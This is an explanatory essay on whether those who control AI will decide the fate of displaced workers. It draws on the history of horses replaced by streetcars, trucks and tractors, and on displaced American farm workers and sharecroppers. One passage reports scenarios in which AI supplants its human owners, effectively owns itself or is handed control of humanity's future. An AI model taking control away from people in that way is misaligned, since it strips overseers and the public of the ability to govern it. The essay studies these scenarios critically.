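# Who decides how advanced AI is used when human labour is displaced: concentrated control and the comparison with horses

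## The argument, and why workers are compared with horses

The concentration argument is the claim that once artificial intelligence (AI) replaces most human labour, the few people who control AI will decide what happens to everyone else. Economists, AI executives and newspaper columnists all discuss it, and many of them compare workers with horses. Engines took over horses' work in the first half of the twentieth century, and most of the horses disappeared, having had no part in the decision. Much of the disagreement is about whether workers today are in the position of the horses or of the people around the horses.

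AI does not yet do most paid work. By late 2026 the strongest models act as agents, carrying a task through many steps without a person directing each one, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. Some effect on hiring is visible. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford economists who found in payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. The drop is steep, but it covers only beginners in selected fields and is far from a general collapse of work.

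### Five premises

Laid out as a chain, the argument runs like this:

1. AI comes to do most paid work more cheaply than people do it.
2. Income moves from workers to owners.
3. People lose the leverage they had while others needed them.
4. Control of AI lies with few people.
5. Those few use their control as they see fit and do not hand the decision to anyone else.

Therefore those few decide what happens to the rest.

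Premises 1 and 2 are economic, 3 and 4 are political (though the fourth also depends a good deal on company law), and 5 is about motives. The conclusion requires all five. If AI took over most paid work but nearly everyone owned a decent stake in it, wages would vanish without making anyone dependent. If a handful of companies owned everything but voters could still tax and regulate them, the companies would be rich but voters would still decide how AI is used. The whole argument is also less likely to hold than its individual premises suggest. Someone who gives each premise a four in five chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together a chance of 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

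Displacement, the subject of premise 1, means that a machine takes over work that someone used to keep an animal or pay a person to do. The premise requires less than full automation, in which machines can do all economically useful work at least as cheaply as people. Critics often attack the stronger claim. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that demand for human work would collapse completely only if none of the money anyone spends went to human labour anywhere in the supply chain. He thinks this very unlikely. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and the other 15 percent of spending goes to things such as elder care and live performance, with human labour making up at least 30 percent of their value. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent, of the total. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts zero, but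 it is a much weaker reply to the concentration argument, because workers who earn 4.5 percent of income cannot stop much of the economy by staying at home, unless their work happens to be a bottleneck.

Capital is whatever people own that yields income, such as machinery, buildings, software and the data centres in which AI models run. A share in a company is a claim on part of its capital. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the rest, the capital share, goes to owners. For example, a country might earn 100 and pay 60 of it to workers. If AI doubles the country's income to 200 while the labour share drops from 60 to 40 percent, workers' income rises from 60 to 80, but owners' income rises from 40 to 120. So premise 2 can be true while wages rise. In the model in *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), each further task that machines take over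 lowers the labour share but may or may not lower the wage. New tasks for people push the labour share back up.

The political part of the argument depends mostly on leverage, the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as work, taxes, military service or obedience. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If that need disappears, he fears, a small group with enormous wealth could in effect control government policy, and ordinary citizens would have no leverage against it. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models).

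Others describe the same loss in narrower settings. Kulveit and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. A small part of their account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is that unions lose leverage once an employer can use AI instead. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the idea to public revenue, citing oil states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, whose governments depend on oil income and so have less reason to respond to their citizens. The paper exaggerates in saying that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Described accurately, the Gulf cases fit the concentration argument better, because rulers there have shared very little power even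 while sharing a good deal of money.

Control rights are the legal or practical power to decide how an asset is used, and they can be held separately from the right to its income. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company receives a small part of its profits but has no say over what its models do, while a founder whose shares carry extra votes can run a company with a small part of its income. Premise 4 is about control rights, so wide share ownership would not by itself refute it. Amodei more or less grants the premise. Fortune (2026) quotes him as uncomfortable with a concentration of power that came about "almost overnight, almost by accident". Dillow (2026), writing from the left in *Marx on AI*, objects to writers who ask how "we" should use technology, because he thinks some capitalists will decide that themselves, in their own interests.

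That leaves motives, where the argument is usually at its thinnest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment; one would also have to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is right, and it also shows how modest the conclusion of the five premises is. It concerns who decides. The few might decide generously. Amodei holds up Rockefeller and Carnegie as industrialists who felt they owed society something, and he wants the winners of the AI boom to give away both wealth and power. If they did so, everyone else would be comfortable because of a choice that somebody else had made. (He also wants progressive taxation, which would take that choice out of the givers' hands.)

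### From Leontief's tractors to a telephone company

The comparison with horses entered this debate through Wassily Leontief, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1973 for his method of tracing how industries supply one another. *The race between machines and humans*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, attributes the comparison to a 1952 text, but the lines it quotes mention only workers and machines. The comparison certainly appears in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article that grew out of his testimony to the US Congress. Leontief first used horses to show how productivity statistics can mislead. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises even as horses are being replaced, so high output per worker doesn't show that workers are safe. He then drew a contrast, writing that "human beings are not horses". He thought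 market forces would no longer shorten working hours as they once had, but that people, who can reason and vote, could shorten the hours themselves.

Leontief returned to the subject in *The Distribution of Work and Income*, a September 1982 essay in Scientific American that the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. He wrote that machines had so far displaced muscle and were now taking over functions of the nervous system, so human labour would probably not remain the principal factor of production. If all goods came without work, nobody would earn a wage, and without new income policies everyone would "starve in Paradise". His example of a painless transition was a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. By 1982 machines did most of the work, and the income from the family's capital more than made up for the lost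 wages. The transition was painless because the family that lost the wages also received the income from the capital.

Conversable Economist notes that the example omits the people who left farming. Farming employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers at the start of those fifty years and 2 or 3 percent at the end, so roughly nine in ten of that family's neighbours had left. The farm shows that ownership protects people from displacement, but also that few people may end up as owners.

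In a short newsletter piece in 1983, Leontief observed that a farmer could not put off the tractor by feeding his horses less oats, and that getting rid of them caused no political trouble, "since horses don't vote". He developed the economic argument in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that a wage cut, like a smaller ration of oats, makes the worker or horse cheaper to keep and delays replacement. The delay is temporary because tractors can keep improving without limit, while rations can't be cut below a minimum, which is high for human beings. Left alone, the market would solve the problem of surplus workers as it had solved the problem of surplus horses. If horses had been able to vote, he wrote, the solution would have been very different,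 and Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture, perhaps by charging the cost to national defence. For people he proposed shorter hours, with income transfers to make up the lost pay.

Leontief accepted the two economic premises but hoped the third would prove false. He assumed that people would keep the vote when their labour was no longer needed. Amodei worries that the vote may lose its force at that point. The comparison with horses cannot settle which of them is right, because horses never had the vote.

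Later employment figures did not bear out Leontief's timing. US unemployment was above 10 percent when his 1982 essay appeared, and Conversable Economist notes that it fell below 5.5 percent during several later periods. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) explains why a run of failed predictions offers little reassurance. The number of horses in the United States kept growing as the telegraph and the railway spread, then fell by almost nine tenths in about sixty years. The "lump of labor" fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to share out. An observer in 1900 could have dismissed worries about horses as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", a response that would have been right for decades before it became wrong.

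Even so, the two economists thought people were better placed than horses, because people want some services from other people and can own capital, vote and revolt. The article's own figures weaken the point about capital. The poorest half of any known society has generally owned little more than 5 percent of the wealth, and in 2014 the richest one percent held 48 percent of the world total. The economists' model for spreading ownership is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which Alaskans created by a vote of two to one and which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue ($1,884 in 2014). For most people, then, the protection that comes from owning capital depends on voting.

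The comparison reached a wider public in Britain in 2023, when the telephone company BT was planning to cut 55,000 jobs, up to 10,000 of them through automation, including AI. Its chief digital and innovation officer, Harmeen Mehta, told the business magazine Raconteur that she did not know how horses felt about the car, but that they had not complained about losing their jobs and "didn't go on strike". She called the change part of evolution. Warrington (2023) reported that November, in *BT tech chief sparks AI row after comparing humans to horses*, that union leaders had attacked the analogy. The rest of Mehta's interview was about retraining, an option open to workers but not to horses. Her example was a call centre in Belfast where about 50 workers applied to join her unit and four got full-time roles. Her remark about strikes bears on the concentration argument because workers, unlike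 horses, can strike, but they can win something that way only while the employer needs them.

### Horse, driver, owner

The history of the horse has at least three parts, and people who compare workers with horses rarely say which part they mean.

| Part | When engines arrived | Counterpart with AI | Lesson for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horse | Lost its use and had no say | Someone whose labour nobody needs to buy | Adapting will not save the job; income has to come from elsewhere |
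| The driver or carriage-maker | Lost a trade and could look for another | Someone who retrains or works alongside AI | A hard change, then new work |
| The owner who decides | Chose the engine and settled what became of the horse | Whoever holds control rights over AI | Their fate depends on who this is and what they want |

Optimists compare workers with drivers rather than horses. In a May 2026 column for The Washington Times, Michael McKenna recalled the anxiety that the car caused among people who made a living from raising, training, selling or renting horses. He replied that far more people work in transport now than did then, and that people of average means can travel as only horse owners once could. McKenna does not deny that those who control the new economy will probably be very rich and very powerful, but asks "who really cares", so long as everyone ends up better off. As evidence,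 he lists many inventions, from farming to computers, and says people would not have adopted them if they had not made life better for all. But the people who adopt a machine are seldom the ones it displaces. Farmers, for example, adopted the tractor because it suited them. McKenna also concedes premise 4 by accepting that a few owners will probably have great power, so his optimism depends on what those owners do, or on somebody's ability to stop them.

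Pessimists look at the same decades and think workers resemble the horses. The think tank RethinkX argues that people's adaptability will not save the labour market, because workers need jobs to move into that machines can't do, and those jobs are disappearing. An essay in the magazine Commonweal defends the comparison against the objection that people can learn many jobs and horses only a few. It argues that the important similarity is between machine learning and the engine, which eventually became more efficient than horses at almost everything they had done. If AI reaches that point with human work, the owners of the machines could be the only people with a market income.

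Both lessons fit the history, because trucks needed drivers but not horses. Which one applies to workers depends on whether AI will continue to need something from them, and horse population figures cannot settle that. RethinkX adds that people, unlike horses, can decide who benefits. This compares workers to horses in the economy but to the horses' owners in politics, and it assumes that people will be able to decide who benefits, which the concentration argument denies.

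In another version of the argument, AI itself takes the owner's place, and the few people in control in the original version lose their say along with everyone else. A paper on the Hoover Institution's website compares humanity to horses and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to their human masters. People thrive at first, as horses did, and later become obsolete. *Gradual Disempowerment* allows for AI systems that effectively own themselves. By November 2026, people in Silicon Valley were using the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity will or should choose to hand control of its future to AI. Parekh (2026) describes and rejects this view in *AI: 'Handoverism'*.

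## How engines replaced horses, and who made the choices

For about 150 years, new machinery gave horses more work. England's great age of canals began around 1750, and a horse towing a barge could move some fifty times the load it could pull in a cart. Cheap transport led people to ship far more goods, and demand for horses across the country held steady or grew, though some observers had expected it to fall sharply. It is hard to say whether more horses worked along the canal routes themselves, according to the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

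Railways ruined the coach services that ran beside them, but the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1831 the owner of an English coach service foresaw "annihilation", and between Liverpool and Manchester the number of coaches fell from twenty-nine a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. Horses were still needed to bring goods to the station and take them away at the other end.

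A machine is a substitute for a worker (or an animal) if adding more machines lowers the value of their work, and a complement if it raises that value. Railways were a substitute for horses on long journeys and a complement on short ones, and the second effect was larger. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) reports that the number of teamsters, who drove teams of horses, rose 328 percent in ten large American cities between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose 105 percent. Railway companies tended to own the largest fleets of horses in town.

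The horses benefited little from all this demand. Feed and stabling on city land were so expensive that owners found it cheaper to work a few horses to death than to keep more and work them less, and the average streetcar horse had a life expectancy of barely two years. In 1872 an epidemic of horse influenza brought Philadelphia to a complete halt for several days, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Horses*. Horses could not use the city's dependence on them to bargain for better treatment, as a human workforce could have.

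The city was also where horses first lost work on a large scale, to electric streetcars. At the start of 1893 horses pulled every streetcar in New York. By 1899 the city's street railway company was spending 17.89 cents a mile on horse traction and 10.06 cents on electric traction, as Scientific American's *Electric Street Cars Are More Efficient Than Horses* recorded that June. Nationally, animals worked 69.7 percent of street-railway track in 1890 and 1.1 percent in 1902, according to census figures in *Single Track Mileage* on the website Chest of Books. Trucks then took over deliveries and haulage, though milk companies kept horses for decades because a horse could learn the route and move the wagon along while the milkman walked to and from the doors.

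### From ploughing to the whole farm

Most American horses worked on farms, and there the change took much longer. The standard account is by two economic historians, Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By then the number of horses off farms was already falling fast, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. (The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia gives a much milder drop for cities, 50 percent between 1910 and 1930, but without a count. Olmstead and Rhode's figures come from an economist at the Department of Agriculture and are probably the better guide.)

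The first gasoline tractors weighed between 20,000 and 30,000 pounds and were good for ploughing and not much else. White (2008) explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that ploughing took more power than any other farm task, so farmers often kept one or two extra horses all year just for that. A tractor that could only plough could replace those extra horses but not the rest of the team, because it was too low and heavy to drive through growing corn or cotton, which farmers had to weed several times a season.

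A 1922 study, which Gross (2017) builds on in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that the ordinary tractor could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing grain but only 38 percent of those in row crops. A corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor could not do, and with five or six horses it could do every job without a tractor. A corn farmer who bought a tractor would therefore have saved a horse or two at most. Gross checks this against county records and finds that between 1925 and 1930 tractors spread faster in counties with more wheat, but no faster in counties with more corn. In the 1930s the pattern reversed.

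Improvements to the tractor let it replace horses in more kinds of farm work. International Harvester built prototypes of the Farmall in 1924 and began selling it widely in 1925. It had high ground clearance and could plough, cultivate between rows and drive harvesting equipment. International Harvester's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, which survived only because the company's president had set money aside. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. In 1934 International Harvester brought out a small model for farms that had managed with a single horse or mule. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. Yet in 1940 about four fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

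Replacing horses with engines freed much cropland. American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. A mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres. Once a tractor could do the horse's work, the farmer could grow crops to sell on those acres instead.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would, even if someone else does it better. Economists often use this idea to argue that machines cannot make workers redundant. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that it was "nonsensical" to imagine robots with a comparative advantage in everything. They are right by definition, but the same definition applied to horses,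 and the paper uses a small example to show why comparative advantage did not stop engines from replacing them.

Suppose that in one day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for every acre it ploughs, and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Now take a farmer who has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare hauling:

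- With the tractor alone, ploughing takes 3/5 of the day, which leaves 2/5 × 50 = 20 ton-miles to sell.
- If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor needs only 2/5 of the day for the other two, which leaves 3/5 × 50 = 30 ton-miles.

The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer. If hauling pays 5 cents a ton-mile (the prices here are only for illustration), that comes to 50 cents. Keeping the horse alive and able to work might cost 60 cents. The farmer then loses 10 cents a day by keeping it, even though it is doing the job in which it has a comparative advantage. Comparative advantage ensures that the horse has some best use, but that use may still earn less than the horse's upkeep.

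A tractor twice as good at both jobs would still give up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it worked, so each acre the horse worked would free the tractor for as much hauling as before. The horse's work loses value if the price of hauling falls, which is likely once there are plenty of trucks and tractors to do it.

Cheaper feed helped horses compete with tractors. Hay prices fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced the number of animals eating hay and increased the supply of crops. Horses also became cheaper, and by 1925 a grown horse sold for less than half its 1915 price, adjusted for inflation. Leontief had imagined a farmer trying to put off the tractor by cutting his horses' rations. Lower feed prices similarly made horses cheaper to keep, and they did delay the tractor for a while. Olmstead and Rhode think these lower prices explain why so many studies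 found little difference in cost between horses and tractors over several decades.

In the example, suppose feed makes up half of the 60 cents. If its price halves, upkeep falls to 45 cents, and a horse that earns 50 is worth keeping again. But if the price of hauling then drops to 4 cents, the horse earns 40 and loses money again. One reader of the essay asked why the value of a horse's work fell faster than the price of its feed. The author's best guess was that other costs, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time, did not fall with the price of hay.

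The evidence on farmers' time supports that guess. Olmstead and Rhode report that American farmers still spent 792 million hours looking after horses in 1944, roughly 60 hours for each horse and mule on farms. Farmers also got less and less work in return, and they had to feed the animals even when idle, whereas tractors used fuel only when running. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a 1959 report for the Department of Agriculture, Csorba found that about two thirds of the farms still using work animals in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

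The economic historian Gregory Clark reached the same conclusion about England, where the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, quotes his explanation that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it "did not pay for their feed". The same arithmetic can apply to human workers, though their wages also depend on what new work appears.

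### Farmers, firms and breeders

The number of horses in the United States depended on millions of separate decisions, not on one person or company. Streetcar companies, department stores and delivery firms each compared the cost of a stable with the cost of a motor. Several million farmers did the same for their own fields, and those with large farms and good credit generally bought tractors first. Lenders also had some influence, since supporters of the horse complained that local banks would accept a tractor as security for a loan but not a horse. Farmers went on buying tractors despite opposition from the Horse Association of America, which blamed the tractor for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, arguing that it made farmers buy the power and fuel they had once raised themselves.

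One farmer's choice also changed the prices that others faced. Caterpillar dealers in California accepted horses as part payment for tractors, then shipped the horses to the South to keep down the supply in California. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse had already halved since 1920. Cheap horses from elsewhere delayed the adoption of tractors there. The land that tractors freed almost certainly pushed down crop prices everywhere, including for farmers who had kept their horses.

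Tractor making, unlike farming, was very concentrated, with International Harvester holding 60 percent of the market in 1929 and Deere another 21 percent. But once a company sold a tractor, the buyer controlled what it did and which horses it replaced. The history of horses is therefore good evidence that displacement can be nearly complete when many separate owners make decisions based on cost. The concentration argument is about a few owners keeping control of the machines. Tractor makers did not keep that control, so the history of horses is poor evidence for or against the argument.

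Breeders' decisions mattered most for the number of horses, and they acted early. In 1920, 73 percent of American farms had horses but only 1.5 percent had a stallion, so most farmers depended on others to produce the next generation. Olmstead and Rhode treat breeding as an investment. They use Tobin's q, the market price of an asset divided by the cost of producing a new one. If the ratio is above 1, it pays to produce more. If a grown horse sells for $100 and a colt costs $125 to raise, the ratio is 0.8, and buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising one. Olmstead and Rhode calculated this ratio for horses year by year and compared it with the number of colts. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by about 7 to 9 percent, spread over several years.

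Breeding declined well before the number of working horses did. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it had typically fallen below a third of its level ten years earlier. The number of farm horses and mules old enough to work didn't peak until 1923. In most years from the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the pulling power that farmers added, though in 1930 they still supplied 60 percent of the power on farms. The herd's average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Government officials worried about a coming shortage of work animals, and in 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year that the country needed to maintain its herd.

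Most horses worked less, grew old and were not replaced, rather than going to slaughter when a tractor arrived. Csorba's report compares the number of horses and mules killed in federally inspected plants with the number that "disappeared" from farms, meaning the net fall in the herd from one year to the next. In 1940 the plants killed about 19,000 animals, 6 percent of the 314,000 that disappeared. The share peaked at just under 49 percent in 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. From 1940 to 1958 the plants killed about 3.4 million animals, around 30 percent of the fall in the herd. These percentages are rough because the net fall leaves out deaths that births made up for, which makes slaughter look more common than it was, and the count of animals killed leaves out plants without federal inspection. Olmstead and Rhode think farmers' attachment to their animals kept the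 early figures low.

### Was the replacement sudden?

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Andy Jones wrote that 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He took this as a sign that steady progress in a technology can bring sudden replacement. The population figures in Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) do not support the 90 percent figure. The table lists them alongside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractors' share of pulling power on farms.

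| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Change over ten years | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | −59% | 97% |

The herd shrank by about 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and Csorba's slightly different figures give almost the same result. The steepest twenty-year fall in Kilby's series, from 1940 to 1960, was 78 percent, which is still less than Jones claims. A decline of roughly the size Jones describes took more than forty years, from the herd's peak in 1918 to 1960, when it was 88 percent smaller.

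Jones's broader point still holds within particular uses of horses, where replacement was sudden. Horses almost vanished from the street railways in twelve years, and the number of horses off farms fell by 89 percent in the fifteen years to 1925, which is close to the pace Jones had in mind, though earlier and for a much smaller group. The corn farm shows how this can happen. While the tractor could do only some of the jobs, the farmer still needed nearly the whole team, so improvements to the tractor replaced hardly any horses. Once the tractor could do the last few jobs, the farmer could replace the whole team at once.

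Across the country, these sudden changes added up to a long decline, because farms grew different crops, horses kept getting cheaper and a healthy horse could work for years. Much of the progress in tractors came in a few steps, such as the Farmall, which might easily have arrived later if International Harvester's president had agreed with his executives.

The replacement of horses was also settled earlier than the population figures suggest. Someone who watched only the number of working horses would have seen nothing wrong until after 1923, and by then many breeders had already left the business. New hires are the closest equivalent to colts in employment statistics. An employer who expects AI to take over a job can keep the people who do it but stop recruiting, and total employment will barely change at first. The drop in employment among workers in their early twenties in fields exposed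 to AI fits that pattern, but it would also fit an ordinary slump in hiring. Young people who cannot get into one trade can also try another.

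## What happened to the people who worked with horses

People who lost their work with horses could look for other jobs, and how they fared depended largely on what they owned and when the work disappeared. The largest group worked on farms. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor saved American farmers at least 3.44 billion hours a year, roughly the work of 1.72 million people.

For the years up to 1944, Olmstead and Rhode rely on the Department of Agriculture's estimate that tractors saved 1.7 billion hours of labour a year, 940 million in the fields and 760 million in looking after animals. The department made no such estimate for later years, when farmers were also buying combines and cotton pickers that worked best with a tractor or had their own engines. Olmstead and Rhode therefore calculated how many extra hours the main field crops of 1959 would have taken at the 1944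 rate of work, and found 1.55 billion before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. They credit the tractor with three quarters of the saving before the harvest and none of the saving during it. Farmers also saved about 0.58 billion hours on looking after horses, after subtracting the extra time they spent on tractor repairs.

- Saving between 1944 and 1959: 0.75 × 1.55 + 0.58 ≈ 1.74 billion hours
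- Total by 1960: 1.70 + 1.74 = 3.44 billion hours
- At 2,000 hours a year for each worker: 1.72 million workers

Farm workers usually put in fewer than 1,800 hours a year, so the true number of people is probably higher than 1.72 million. At 1,700 hours each, it would be about 2 million. Farms had about 1.8 workers each in 1960, so Olmstead and Rhode divide 1.72 million by 1.8 to estimate that there would have been 956,000 more farms without the tractor. The average farm would then have had 239 acres instead of 297. They call this calculation crude, but it seems reasonable because the number of workers per farm had barely changed in fifty years.

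These figures measure work that farms no longer needed, not the number of people dismissed. Some families lost their farms, while others left for better wages in town and tractors did the work they left behind. The tractor accounts for only about 27 percent of the fall in farm employment after 1910, though that too is a low estimate. Hired hands also lost leverage over pay when farmers no longer needed them in the busiest weeks of the year. Farmers liked the tractor partly because it let them plough and plant on time without depending on hired help.

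### Drivers, blacksmiths and carriage-makers

A truck needed a driver just as a wagon did, and in towns the new driving jobs soon outnumbered the jobs lost in the horse trades. The table gives Census Bureau figures for three occupations.

| Occupation | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, bus and taxi drivers, including chauffeurs | 46,000 | 285,000 | 972,000 | 1,515,000 |
| Semi-skilled workers in car factories | 21,000 | 125,000 | 170,000 | 208,000 |
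| Blacksmiths and forge workers | 238,000 | 209,000 | 136,000 | 99,000 |

Nobody knows how many of the new drivers had once driven horses, because the census counted the people in each occupation every ten years but did not follow individuals from one job to the next. The counts are rough, and the Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* advises readers to treat them as trends. They do show that there were plenty of driving jobs for former team drivers. Garages also replaced stables, and by 1940 the country had 448,000 car mechanics and 245,000 attendants at filling stations and car parks.

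The drivers' union also moved from horses to trucks. Drivers of horse teams founded the International Brotherhood of Teamsters in 1903, and within a decade it was admitting motor drivers and had added "chauffeurs" to its name. It kept the word "teamster" and the two horses' heads in its emblem. The union could survive the switch to trucks because its strength came from its members' ability to stop deliveries, which truck drivers could do as well as team drivers. Its survival is weaker evidence of how individual members fared, since a union can replace old drivers with young ones just as an employer can.

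The number of blacksmiths fell more slowly. In 1940 there were 42 percent as many blacksmiths and forge workers as in 1910. The trade would have shrunk at least that fast if every blacksmith had worked until retirement or death and nobody new had joined. If 3 percent of workers retire or die each year and are not replaced, about 40 percent (0.97³⁰) remain after thirty years. In practice, some young men did become blacksmiths in those years, and some older ones left the trade early.

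Carriage-making shrank much faster. Cars replaced carriages well before tractors replaced plough horses. The Census Bureau's *Carriages and Wagons and Materials* (1922) records 69,928 wage earners in the trade in 1909 and 24,682 in 1919, a fall of 65 percent. Retirement at 3 percent a year would have removed only about a quarter of these workers, so roughly four in ten must have left for other reasons. The number of workshops fell from 5,492 to 2,544, and nearly half of those still open in 1919 did only repairs.

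Car factories added about 104,000 semi-skilled jobs between 1910 and 1920, more than twice the 45,000 that carriage-making lost, but the new jobs were often far from the old ones. The leading states for carriages in 1919 were Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and Kentucky, while car-making was gathering around Detroit. By 1928, Detroit-area firms made 15 of the 18 leading makes of car, according to *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001). A carriage painter in Kentucky might well have had the skills for a car factory but still have had to move several hundred miles to use them.

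### How landlords removed Southern tenants

In the cotton South, many people who worked with mules owned neither the land nor the mule. A sharecropper farmed a plot with the landlord's animals and tools in return for part of the crop. Tenants who brought their own mule and equipment kept a larger part. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley 1983) explains that in most of the Deep South the law treated a sharecropper as an employee. The landlord owned the crop and owed the sharecropper some of it as pay.

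For a while, landlords who had tractors still needed these families for the cotton harvest. A tractor could prepare the ground, but people still picked cotton by hand, and the harvest needed many pickers at once. A landlord who sent his tenants away in spring risked having nobody to pick in autumn. Informed observers in the 1920s therefore expected tenants to stay until someone built a practical cotton-picking machine.

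They turned out to be wrong, because the Depression left many people looking for day work, and landlords could hire them to pick the cotton. In 1933 Congress set up the Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA), which raised crop prices by paying landowners to leave part of their land unplanted. With less cotton to grow, landlords needed fewer workers, and Yelnosky (2023) dates the first evictions to the following winter. Landowners used government payments to buy tractors. Each eviction probably also made the next one easier, because the evicted family joined the day labourers available for hire. Whatley concludes that the Depression and the AAA together caused landlords to replace tenants and mules with machines and wage workers.

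The AAA gave landlords another reason to evict tenants, because tenants were entitled to a share of its payments and wage labourers were not. Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, a 1944 study of race in the United States, reports that the average payment to a plantation tenant rose from $11 in 1934 to $27 in 1937, when a typical tenant family had about $300 in cash income. At the 1937 rate, a landlord with fifty tenants could have kept an extra $1,350 a year by making them all day labourers. Myrdal thinks this may be the main reason most of the fall in tenant numbers came after 1935, although the evictions had begun earlier.

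The AAA's contracts required landlords to keep their normal number of tenants, but the rule had no legal force. Time's *Bootleg Slavery*, an article from the 1930s, describes landlords who learned this from their lawyers, kept the money and evicted tenants. Before the programme, tenants had received about 60 percent of cotton income and landlords 40 percent. The AAA conceded that these shares might now be reversed. Some 7,000 sharecroppers wrote to its head to protest. They had few other ways to object, since the programme's local committees had no places for tenants (Holley, *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program*). In 1935 the agency dismissed several of its lawyers after they tried to make landlords keep the same tenants.

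For decades historians blamed the AAA for the evictions without much statistical evidence. Depew, Fishback and Rhode's *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013) tested the claim and found that the programme played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black "managing tenants", who ran their holdings more independently than croppers did. The tractor alone is therefore a poor explanation, since landlords could buy tractors in the 1920s and mostly kept their tenants. They evicted tenants when public money and a surplus of cheap labour made it profitable.

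Unlike city teamsters, displaced Black tenants could seldom get jobs driving the new machines. Myrdal notes that most of the South's farm machinery was on farms with white operators and that employers found it easier to recruit white workers who could run it. He expected Black workers to get only seasonal work, and to lose even that if machines took over the picking.

### Did votes, unions and land make the difference?

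Landowning farmers benefited most from the farm programme. They had votes and places on the local committees, and the government paid them for land they did not plant. Macmillan's *Casualties in the Countryside*, a textbook chapter, describes how these payments won President Franklin Roosevelt the loyalty of farmers with enough land to qualify. Black tenants had no comparable political influence over him. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, and Roosevelt needed the support of white Southern Democrats in Congress. Whatley argues that this made it politically convenient to side with the landlords. Tenants of both races formed the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union in 1934, but refusing to work gave little leverage to tenants whose landlords were already trying to remove them.

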